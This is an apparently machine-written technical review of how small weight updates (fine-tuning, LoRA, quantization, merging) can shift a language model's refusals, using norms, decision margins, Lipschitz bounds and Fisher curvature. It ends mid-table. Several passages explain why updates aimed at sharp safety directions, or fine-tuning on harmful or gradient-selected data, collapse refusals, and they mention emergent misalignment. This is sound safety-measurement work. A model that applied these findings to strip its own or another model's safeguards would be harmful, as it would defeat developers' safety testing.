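# Bounding behavioral drift from small weight changes in large models

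## Small weight changes and what it means for behavior to stay the same

A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, then test how it behaves, for example whether it refuses to help with crimes or weapons. The weights usually change again after testing, because developers train the model further on new data, compress it for cheaper hardware, merge it with another model or fix a fault. Each change leaves the model with slightly different weights from the ones that passed the tests, so someone has to decide whether the old test results still hold.

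Rerunning every test would show whether behavior has changed, but Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that this is often impractical, because it takes computing power and time and the data may no longer be available. They also note that even well-meant updates can damage a model's alignment, meaning its trained tendency to behave as its developers intended. A measurement on the weights that could predict whether safety behavior will survive an update would therefore be very useful.

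European rules already require developers to judge whether a model has changed materially, but don't give them such a measurement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks providers of the most advanced models to update their safety report when a model's capabilities or propensities change materially, which further training can cause. A provider that intends to release the changed model must complete the full risk assessment first. The Code also allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The conditions for this concern foreseeable risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences between the models, and none uses a distance between weights.

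An even cruder test applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Most fine-tuning falls below that threshold, whether or not the model still refuses the requests it used to refuse.

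### How weights change after testing

Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes the result on. The update is Δθ = θ − θ₀, where θ₀ is all the weights before a change and θ is all the weights after it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical inner width of 8 for matrices about 4,096 numbers wide. For a square matrix of that size, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021),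 the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers for GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. Although the developer trains fewer numbers, adding BA to the original matrix will usually change all 16.8 million entries.

The other methods involve less training or none. Merging averages the weights of several models, or adds one model's update to another's weights. Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Editing changes a few chosen matrices to alter a particular fact or behavior. Rounding errors have no particular direction, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss on the new data, and this difference matters more than the size of the update.

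### When an update counts as small

The size of a weight update can be measured in several ways. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the update's entries. The L2 norm, called the Frobenius norm when the update is a matrix, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch any input. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix acts, so a LoRA update with inner width 8 has rank at most 8. Another measure is the number of weights that changed.

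These measures can disagree even on a matrix with four rows and four columns. All four updates below have the same L2 norm.

| Update to a 4 × 4 matrix | Weights touched | L1 norm | L2 norm | Spectral norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single entry of 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 along the diagonal | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 in every entry | 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 in every entry, with row signs ++++, +−+−, ++−−, +−−+ | 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

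The single-entry update has the smallest L1 norm and ties for the largest spectral norm. The last two rows differ only in their signs, yet the all-positive update can stretch an input twice as far as the mixed-sign one. When the input is four equal numbers, all the contributions add up under the all-positive update, but most cancel under the mixed-sign one.

The gap is wider at the scale of a real model. A rank-8 matrix has a spectral norm of at least its L2 norm divided by √8 (about 2.8), while random noise spread over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of roughly its L2 norm divided by 32. A rank-8 LoRA update with the same L2 norm as random noise can therefore stretch some inputs at least eleven times as much as the noise can stretch any input.

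A raw norm also means little unless we know how large the original weights were. Relative weight change divides the norm of the update by the norm of the original weights. If every entry of the original 4 × 4 matrix were 1 or −1, its L2 norm would be 4, and each update in the table would be a 10% change. The percentage also depends on which weights are included. If a model has 32 layers with equal norms and one layer changes by 10%, the relative weight change over the whole model is only about 1.8%.

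Researchers measure the size of a weight change differently, which makes their distances hard to compare. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scale a random change to each layer's norm, so a step of 0.1 moves every layer by 10% of its norm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add noise of the same typical size to every weight, regardless of how large the layer's weights are. With noise of 0.01 per weight, a model of seven billion weights moves a total L2 distance of about 840, so the same change can look small by the first number and large by the second.

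### When behavior counts as unchanged

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software running the model either samples a token according to those probabilities or always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

In the strictest sense, a model's behavior is unchanged only if its next-token probabilities stay the same on every prompt. The usual measure of how much they differ is KL divergence. If p is the old model's distribution over next tokens and q is the new model's, the KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, usually averaged over the positions in a text. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

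A looser standard requires only that the model make the same choices. This depends on the margin, the gap in log-probability between the model's original preferred output and the strongest alternative. The choice changes when a weight update makes the margin negative.

Suppose a harmful request leaves the model with two plausible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, with logits of 5.0 and 4.8. The margin in favor of refusal is 0.2, so the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55. An update then shifts the margin by 0.3 toward compliance, to −0.1. The refusal probability under sampling falls only to about 0.475, but under greedy decoding the model goes from always refusing this request to never refusing it. The KL divergence at this token is about 0.011. If the other 99 tokens of a 100-token text keep their probabilities, the average over the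 text is about 0.0001.

A shift of the same size in the other direction would also give a KL divergence of about 0.011, but it would raise the refusal probability to 0.62 and would not cause a flip. If the margin had started at 5, losing 0.3 would have lowered the refusal probability only from 0.993 to 0.991. The three shifts are the same size, but they differ in direction and in how close the model already was to the boundary.

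Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how these quantities relate on average in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. A small disturbance changes the margin in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The share of flipped tokens therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the flips. The ratio of the flipped share to that square root varied fourfold between models and texts. The ratio of the flipped share to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was far steadier, with a median of 1.05.

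Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and there is good reason not to apply the result to it. The derivation assumes that a disturbance lowers margins about as often as it raises them. This held for compression, where a median of 50.4% of shifts at fragile positions were downward. But fine-tuning that makes a model more compliant across all requests lowers the margins of its refusals. Every refusal with a margin smaller than the decrease then flips, instead of about half of them.

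The flip rate also doesn't determine how much accuracy changes, or in which direction. On Gemma-3-4B, Felicio compared two pruning methods at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on grade-school mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares whole answers and defines flips as those that go from correct to incorrect or the reverse. It uses flips to measure distance between models, and accuracy to measure capability. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) splits flips into gains and losses. If a compressed model loses 60 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 60 others, its accuracy is unchanged, although 12% of its answers have flipped. Similarly, a model can refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests both before and after an update, but fail to refuse a different five after the update.

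Most safety studies rely on an aggregate measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates are often not comparable, because each depends on the prompts, the judge that decides what counts as success, the decoding settings and the number of tries. For example, a request that succeeds 2% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries 64% of the time. Judges can also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, and a model with no safety training scored as safer than it was because it repeated safety instructions from its prompt, which the keyword detector counted as refusals.

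Even with all of this held fixed, refusals vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). Each response was judged a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict every time. Under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% still changed between seeds, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and noise in the judge. The weights did not change in any of these runs, so a comparison that runs the old and the new model once each will find some changed verdicts even if the update did nothing. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, roughly as one would expect if margins are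 small where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

In the most demanding everyday sense, a model is "unchanged" if it has kept the same values, so that it would act on the same priorities on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the tests. No finite list of prompts can establish this. This matters in practice because fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can bring out harmful behavior on unrelated prompts, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment.

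### Most directions, the worst direction and the directions training takes

An update has a direction as well as a size. Its direction is set by which weights it raises, which it lowers, and in what proportions. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of direction at matched L2 norms and scored the models on whether their answers were correct or safe.

For most directions, they drew the weight change at random, and different draws gave nearly identical results. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, they showed with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, over 90% of all directions leave the score on a standard set of harmful requests unchanged. Peng and colleagues had earlier used the term "safety basin" for such a region, where random weight changes are harmless.

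Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, meaning the weight change that does the most damage at a given distance. In that direction, the models lost all the tested capabilities, including safety, at the smallest step the researchers plotted.

Moving the weights in the directions that training takes had effects in between, which depended on the training data. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and moved the original model's weights in a straight line toward each. The model behaved much as it did under random changes when the weights moved toward Alibaba's further-trained version. The safe region was narrower and had a steeper edge in the direction of a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Refusals collapsed quickly when the weights moved toward a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, while performance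 in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

Geometry explains much of the gap between random and trained directions. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Noise of 0.01 per weight moves the model a total distance of about 840, but typically only about 0.008 along any one such direction. A fine-tuning update of length 1 that pointed exactly along a harmful direction would move the model more than a hundred times as far in that direction as the noise typically does.

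So a guarantee for most directions can hold with high confidence and still not cover the update a developer is about to make. A guarantee for the worst direction covers every update of the same length or less, but it only holds for lengths at which the worst direction is still harmless. Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that these lengths are very short. Tests on real fine-tuning runs cover directions that fine-tuning actually takes, but only for the datasets someone has tried, and the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B show how much can change from one dataset to the next.

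## Worst-case bounds from Lipschitz constants

A developer can guard against the worst direction without finding it, by calculating an upper bound on how much any update of a given size could change the model's output. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, because moving x by 0.1 always moves the result by 0.3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant, because it keeps getting steeper as x grows.

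A neural network can have one Lipschitz constant in its inputs and another in its weights. The first limits how far the output can move when the prompt changes and the weights stay fixed, and the second does the same for a change in the weights with the prompt fixed. Judging a weight update requires the constant in the weights. Calculating it also requires the constant in the inputs, because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to every later layer.

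### How a change spreads through the layers

If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an update ΔW changes its output by ΔWx. The length of this change is at most ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the update and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) shows that some input of length ‖x‖ reaches this bound exactly. Training tends to produce updates whose effects come close to the bound. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that gradient updates consist of terms aligned with the layer's inputs, so they act strongly on the inputs that produced them.

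Now put d layers in a row. Between them sits a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't increase the distance between two vectors. Let D_i be the distance between the old and new networks' outputs at layer i. The new matrix magnifies whatever difference arrives from the earlier layers, and the layer's own update adds a fresh difference:

D_i ≤ (‖W_i‖ + ‖ΔW_i‖) × D_{i−1} + ‖ΔW_i‖ × (length of the old network's input to layer i)

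If no input to the whole network is longer than B, the old network's input to layer i is no longer than B times the spectral norms of all the earlier matrices. Working through the layers in this way, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, arrived at a limit for the whole network:

change in output ≤ e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖ΔW_d‖/‖W_d‖)

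Here e is about 2.718, and the result holds only if no layer's relative weight change, measured in spectral norms, exceeds 1/d. If a network has 32 matrices, each with a spectral norm of 1, and an update changes each by 1%, the output can move by at most 0.87 × B. If each matrix instead has a spectral norm of 2 and still changes by 1%, the product of the norms is 2³² and the bound rises to about 3.7 billion × B.

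The factor e comes from rounding up. Without rounding, the same inequality gives a ceiling of B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_d) − 1], where r_i is the relative change in layer i, and the 1/d condition is no longer needed. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) center their analysis in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* on the bracketed term, which depends only on the relative changes. Their simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by two numbers. If both numbers grow by 10%, the output grows by 21%.

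In a simple chain of 32 matrices, changing each by 1% can change the output by up to 1.01³² − 1, or about 37%. Many open language models have 32 blocks with seven large matrices in each, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. If we treat such a model as one chain of 224 matrices, the same 1% changes could change its output by up to about 830%. This is a simplification, because some of the seven matrices work in parallel.

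These figures require every layer's change to push the output in the same direction. In a chain of 32 single numbers multiplied together, raising all of them by 1% changes the output by 37%, but raising half by 1% and lowering the other half by 1% changes it by only 0.16%. A norm measures the size of each change but not its sign, so a bound based on norms is the same in both cases.

The percentages also leave out a factor in Bernstein and colleagues' theorem. A matrix may stretch the change by the most it can and the original signal by the least, which makes the change larger relative to the output. The theorem accounts for this with the condition number κ, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any input. The extra factor is at least κ² per layer, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ over 32 layers with κ = 2. For a LoRA update κ is infinite, because a matrix of rank 8 sends most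 directions to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover LoRA. Bernstein and colleagues drop the factor when they apply the formula to training, and call the result a modelling assumption.

They also tested whether changes compound as the formula suggests. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognize handwritten digits, then moved each layer's weights along the gradient by a set fraction of that layer's norm. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the gradient changed roughly exponentially with the size of the step. The 2-layer network was much more stable. These results support the formula's shape for plain chains of layers, but language models have other parts that change the calculation.

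### Residual connections and normalization

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, use residual connections, which add a block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). This often reduces the effect of an update. If the block's output is a tenth as long as x, changing that output by 1% changes the sum by only about 0.1%. Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that residual connections reduce a network's effective depth.

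Residual connections raise the worst-case bound, however. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 might return its input x unchanged, which makes the sum x + block(x) equal to 2x. The bound then doubles at every residual connection and passes four billion after 32. Large and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sum with a weighted average, (N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × block(x), where N is the number of blocks. If no block magnifies differences, the average doesn't either, however deep the network is.

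Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides them by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This gives the next matrix an input of predictable length, whatever the norms of the earlier matrices. But when the numbers are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies small differences. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues use a worst-case magnification factor of (1 + 1/√ε)^L for L layers in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). With 32 layers and ε = 0.00001, a common setting, that is about 10⁸⁰. A network would come near this only if the numbers were almost equal at every layer.

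### Why attention has no global constant

Attention lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. At each position, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query against every key with a dot product, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant with respect to its inputs if the inputs can be of any size.

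An example with three positions shows why. Suppose each position holds a single number that serves as its query, key and value, and the numbers are 0, 10 and −10. At the first position all the scores are zero, so the output is the average, 0. Changing the first number from 0 to 0.01 shifts the weights toward 10 and moves the output to about 0.67. If the other two numbers were 100 and −100, the same change would move the output to about 58. The output's slope at zero grows with the variance of the numbers, which has no upper limit.

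The bound breaks because attention multiplies inputs by other inputs to get the scores, then uses the results to weight the inputs again. Softmax is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input. The paper reports measured ratios of up to 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2.

Limiting the size of the inputs restores a Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a minor restriction in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs, so their size is bounded. The constant still depends on that bound, and according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on the constant also grow with sequence length. A guarantee calculated for short prompts therefore doesn't extend to long ones.

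Another option is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues score positions by the squared distance between query and key, and compute both with the same matrix. This version has a Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, although their bound grows with sequence length, roughly as √N × log N for N positions. Large and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by the width d of the vectors instead of the usual √d. They prove a constant of 1 for inputs of standard size. Both changes alter what the model computes, so a developer would normally have to make them before training.

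### Training a transformer with a small bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested how much accuracy a language model loses when its Lipschitz constant has to stay small. They used the weighted-average residual connections and the 1/d attention, and removed layer normalization. They trained with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a small, known spectral norm, and constrained the norm of every weight matrix after each step. From these limits they calculated how large the activations could get, and then how much each layer could magnify a change. The resulting bound applies to changes in the inputs, but it also helps bound the effect of weight changes because it limits how much later layers can magnify a change made earlier.

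On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger standard model that Newhouse and colleagues say may not have been carefully tuned. The cost was much higher for models with 145 million weights trained on internet text:

| Largest norm allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
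|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit (standard model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The constrained model matched the standard one only with four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264, which is too large to guarantee anything. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case and that the bound may be very loose.

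*LipNeXt* (2026) reports image classifiers with a billion weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But this constant limits the effect of changing the image rather than the weights, and the design doesn't carry over directly to a language model that uses attention.

### Bounds in the weights

Several papers from 2026 bound the effect of changing a transformer's weights directly. Kövér and colleagues studied transformers that classify strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if ε is above zero and the weights stay within a fixed region, one Lipschitz constant in the weights holds for strings of every length, but they didn't calculate its value. This stability limits their model, because the effect of changing one symbol shrinks as the string gets longer. For long enough strings, no single symbol can change the answer with a fixed margin.

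*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an explicit constant for an attention layer, 3HA³BN³. H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), N is the width, and A and B are the largest entries allowed in the inputs and weights. With 32 heads, a width of 4,096, and A and B equal to 1, the constant is about 6.6 trillion. The bound then only guarantees that changing every weight by a millionth moves an output by at most 6.6 million.

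Such a number is useless for judging an update, but it may be good enough for bounding how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for small transformers that correct transmission errors. The product of the weight norms appears in the final formula only inside a logarithm, where a factor of 10⁸⁰ would add just 184. This doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a refusal will survive an update, because the bound on how far the outputs can move contains the product itself, not its logarithm.

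Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) show in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* how much of a bound's looseness can come from worst-case algebra. They added random noise to the weights of a small transformer built to compute simple logical functions. When they used only mathematics to limit the noise's effect, their bound needed about two billion training examples to become informative. When they replaced one term with a measured value, 8,192 examples were enough, but the bound no longer followed from mathematics alone.

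### From logits to decisions

A refusal is a choice between tokens, so a Lipschitz bound on changes in the logits protects it only if the largest possible change is too small to close the margin between their logits. Two logits can't reverse order if neither can move by more than half the margin between them. *FragileFlow* (2026) applies this condition to random noise in the weights, requiring the Lipschitz constant times the length of the noise to be at most half the margin.

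The noise that Chen and colleagues added to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B has a length of about 840, so guaranteeing that a refusal with a margin of 0.2 survives it would require a Lipschitz constant in the weights below about 0.00012. Yet the model kept its safety score in most random directions. The condition is sufficient, but a model can miss it by a very large factor and still behave the same under most weight changes.

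In the plain-chain calculation, the size of the weight change that is provably safe depends heavily on the margin. Take the earlier example, with logits of 5.0 for refusing and 4.8 for complying, and ignore all other tokens. The two logits form a vector about 6.9 long, and a change shorter than 0.14, or 2% of that length, can't reverse their order. In a chain of 32 matrices, the bound guarantees the refusal only if each matrix changes by less than about 0.06%. If the compliance logit were 0, each matrix could change by about 1.7%. An update of 1% per matrix would therefore be provably harmless when the compliance logit is 0, but not when it is 4.8.

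A bound on logit changes may hold for every prompt, but the margin between the top two logits varies by prompt, so guaranteeing an unchanged output also requires measuring that margin or proving a lower bound on it. Under greedy decoding, a whole answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the guarantee holds at the token with the smallest margin. Under sampling, the answer can still change, but a small bound on logit changes limits how much the probabilities can move. If no logit moves by more than 0.1, no token's probability can change by more than a factor of about 1.22.

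Developers could get much tighter bounds by measuring the inputs that reach each layer instead of assuming the worst case. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses such measurements to choose which weights to edit. With each layer's inputs held fixed, its selection rule keeps the bound on output changes for a set of reference instructions to at most 0.37 times the bound for the targeted instructions. According to the paper, this does not guarantee how the edited model will behave, since an edit in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

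A bound is useful when it covers updates that nobody has made yet or prompts that nobody has tried. It has little practical value if it applies only to known prompts and a finished update, because a developer could run the new model on those prompts. For a useful bound, the model would need small Lipschitz constants without the loss of accuracy that Newhouse and colleagues found, and its refusals would need wide margins. Fine-tuning would also have to keep each layer's update and the resulting weights within the limits used in the calculation. Another approach bounds the outputs directly over a chosen region of weights, which avoids multiplying together the worst cases for each layer.

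## Estimates from local curvature

Lipschitz bounds assume that every layer amplifies a change by the maximum possible amount. For a small enough update, a developer can instead estimate the change in the model's outputs by measuring how sensitive they are to weight changes near the current weights. This estimate is not a guarantee, but it accounts for the update's direction as well as its size.

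### From KL divergence to the Fisher information matrix

Suppose a model's weights move a small distance a in some direction. At a = 0 the old and new models are identical, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Because KL divergence is never negative, this is a minimum, and the slope there is zero. For small a, the KL divergence therefore grows roughly as a², at a rate set by the curvature at the minimum. Halving the step cuts the divergence to about a quarter. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, works out this curvature for next-token predictions. It is the squared rate at which each token's log-probability changes, averaged over the tokens according to their probability.

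Doing the same for all directions at once leads to the formula that *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives:

average KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F, the Fisher information matrix, is an average over many prompts and outputs sampled from the model. Each output contributes a square matrix containing the products of every pair of entries in the gradient of its log-probability. This gradient lists how fast the log-probability changes as each weight changes. When the prompts are harmful requests, F measures how sensitive the model's refusals are to any small change in the weights.

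The formula works well on the earlier example of a model that refuses a request with probability 0.55. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher information about the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.2475 here. An update that shifts the margin by 0.3 should cause a KL divergence of ½ × 0.2475 × 0.3², or 0.0111, and the exact value is 0.0112.

### Where the estimate breaks down

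The quadratic estimate can be badly wrong for larger steps, even with an exact Fisher matrix. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026) gives an example in which one of two outcomes has a probability of 1 in 2,048. Raising that outcome's log-odds by 20.24 produces an estimated KL divergence of 0.1, but the true value is 12.609.

A confident refusal is a very similar case. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request with probability 1 in 2,048, so the margin in favor of refusing is about 7.6. An update that removes the whole margin makes compliance as likely as refusal. The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.014, but the actual value is 0.69, about 49 times as large. The formula uses the curvature at the starting point, where p(1 − p) is tiny because the model is so confident. Low curvature on safety prompts can therefore mean only that the model starts far from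 the boundary between refusing and complying, and that the curvature will increase as it moves toward that boundary. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that neither the KL divergence nor its quadratic approximation is always the larger, so the formula can also overestimate the divergence.

F is also too large to store for a model with seven billion weights, because it would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers often keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses the diagonal to estimate the damage from rounding weights, and warns that the small-step assumption is harder to justify when rounding leaves very few bits.

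Keeping only the diagonal treats each weight as if it acted alone. If 1,000 weights all raise the same logit by the same amount and an update raises them together, the damage estimate from the full matrix is 1,000 times the estimate from the diagonal. If the update raises half of them and lowers the other half by the same amount, the full-matrix estimate is zero. Updates from training are coordinated, so this is a serious weakness for fine-tuning. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried using a diagonal Fisher calculation to estimate how much new knowledge they could write into compressed models, and found it off by a factor of up to 383.

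### Sharp directions and random steps

An eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. If an update moves the weights by a₁ along the first eigenvector, a₂ along the second and so on, the estimate becomes a simple sum:

average KL divergence ≈ ½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

where λ₁ is the first eigenvalue and λ₂ the second. A step of 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 gives a KL divergence of 0.5. The same step along one with eigenvalue 0.01 gives 0.00005. Directions with large eigenvalues are called sharp, and the rest flat.

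A few directions seem to account for much of the curvature on safety prompts. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated Fisher matrices for each weight matrix of a model before safety training. The sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature on safety prompts, compared with 27% on science questions. They used 100 examples of each kind, and a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the low rank is partly a result of the method. The comparison between safety and science is more informative because the same limit applies to both.

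One argument for not worrying about small updates is that, if only a few directions matter, a random step barely moves along them. Suppose that 100 directions out of seven billion are equally sharp and the rest are flat. On average, the sharp directions account for 100 / 7,000,000,000 of a random step's squared length, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. This share typically varies by only about 14% from one random step to the next.

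The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for a step aimed at the sharp directions. Damage grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions, so an aimed step does as much damage as a random step √(7,000,000,000 / 100), or about 8,400, times as long. If the quadratic estimate held over such distances, an aimed update of length 0.1 would do as much damage as the noise of length 840 that Chen and colleagues added to Qwen2.5-7B.

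The reassuring argument therefore depends on fine-tuning being unrelated to the directions that matter for safety. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, because it builds the update from the gradients at the training examples. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that this can force changes elsewhere. To fit a new example, the weights must move some minimum distance along that example's gradient, and any outputs on other prompts that are sensitive to that direction must change too. In the simplest linear case, with one training example, an output half as sensitive to the direction as the trained output changes half as much. Penalizing large weight changes doesn't prevent this, since the weights still have to move far enough to fit the example.

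Their theorem covers squared-error training in which the weights stay close to where they started, and they tested it on linear and small nonlinear models. It gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because it relies on the least sensitive direction among all the example gradients. For language models, *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) hypothesizes that harmless fine-tuning partly undoes safety training because the updates follow a persistent direction left by early training.

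### How a path can bend into sharp directions

Springer and colleagues (February 2026) argue that it isn't enough for a developer to check before training that the fine-tuning gradient is perpendicular to the sharp safety directions, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

Fine-tuning can damage refusals even if its initial gradient is zero in the weights they depend on. Suppose a model has two weights, a and s, that both start at zero, and refusals depend only on s. Let the fine-tuning loss be ½(a − 1)² + as. At the start, the loss has a slope of −1 in a and no slope in s, so training at first changes only a. But the slope in s equals a, so once a grows, training also decreases s. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about −t²/2. The damage to refusals grows as s², and therefore as t⁴.

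In general, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, called the Hessian. Gradient descent with very small steps follows the path

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + ½t² Hg + terms of order t³

Here t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The first term gives the initial direction of the path. The second describes how the path bends away from it, and this term can point into the sharp directions even when g doesn't.

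Springer and colleagues call the dangerous combination the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* The safety Fisher matrix has d sharp directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ. All the other eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* The part of g that lies in the sharp directions has a length of at most ε.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The part of Hg that lies in the sharp directions, weighted by how sharp they are, has a length of at least γ.

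If all three hold, training moves the weights into the sharp directions by a sharpness-weighted distance of at least about ½γt² − εt, minus terms of order t³. Putting the leading term into the quadratic estimate gives damage of at least γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies this early lower bound by 16. If the gradient had overlapped with the sharp directions from the start, the damage would have begun sooner but initially grown only with t², so doubling the time would have quadrupled it.

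The sharp directions can also rotate as training changes the weights. Springer and colleagues show that the drift still grows with t² if the coupling is strong enough relative to the rotation. A defense that removes the sharp component from the gradient once, at the start, enforces only the second part of the condition, and the third part can undo its effect.

### Does the overlap predict harmful behavior?

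Springer and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA with rank 64. Gemini-2.5-Flash then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

Three datasets were ordinary: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca instructions, and 100 random grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Three others contained no openly harmful requests but came from earlier work on breaking safety: bad financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data. The last dataset paired harmful requests with compliant answers.

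| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
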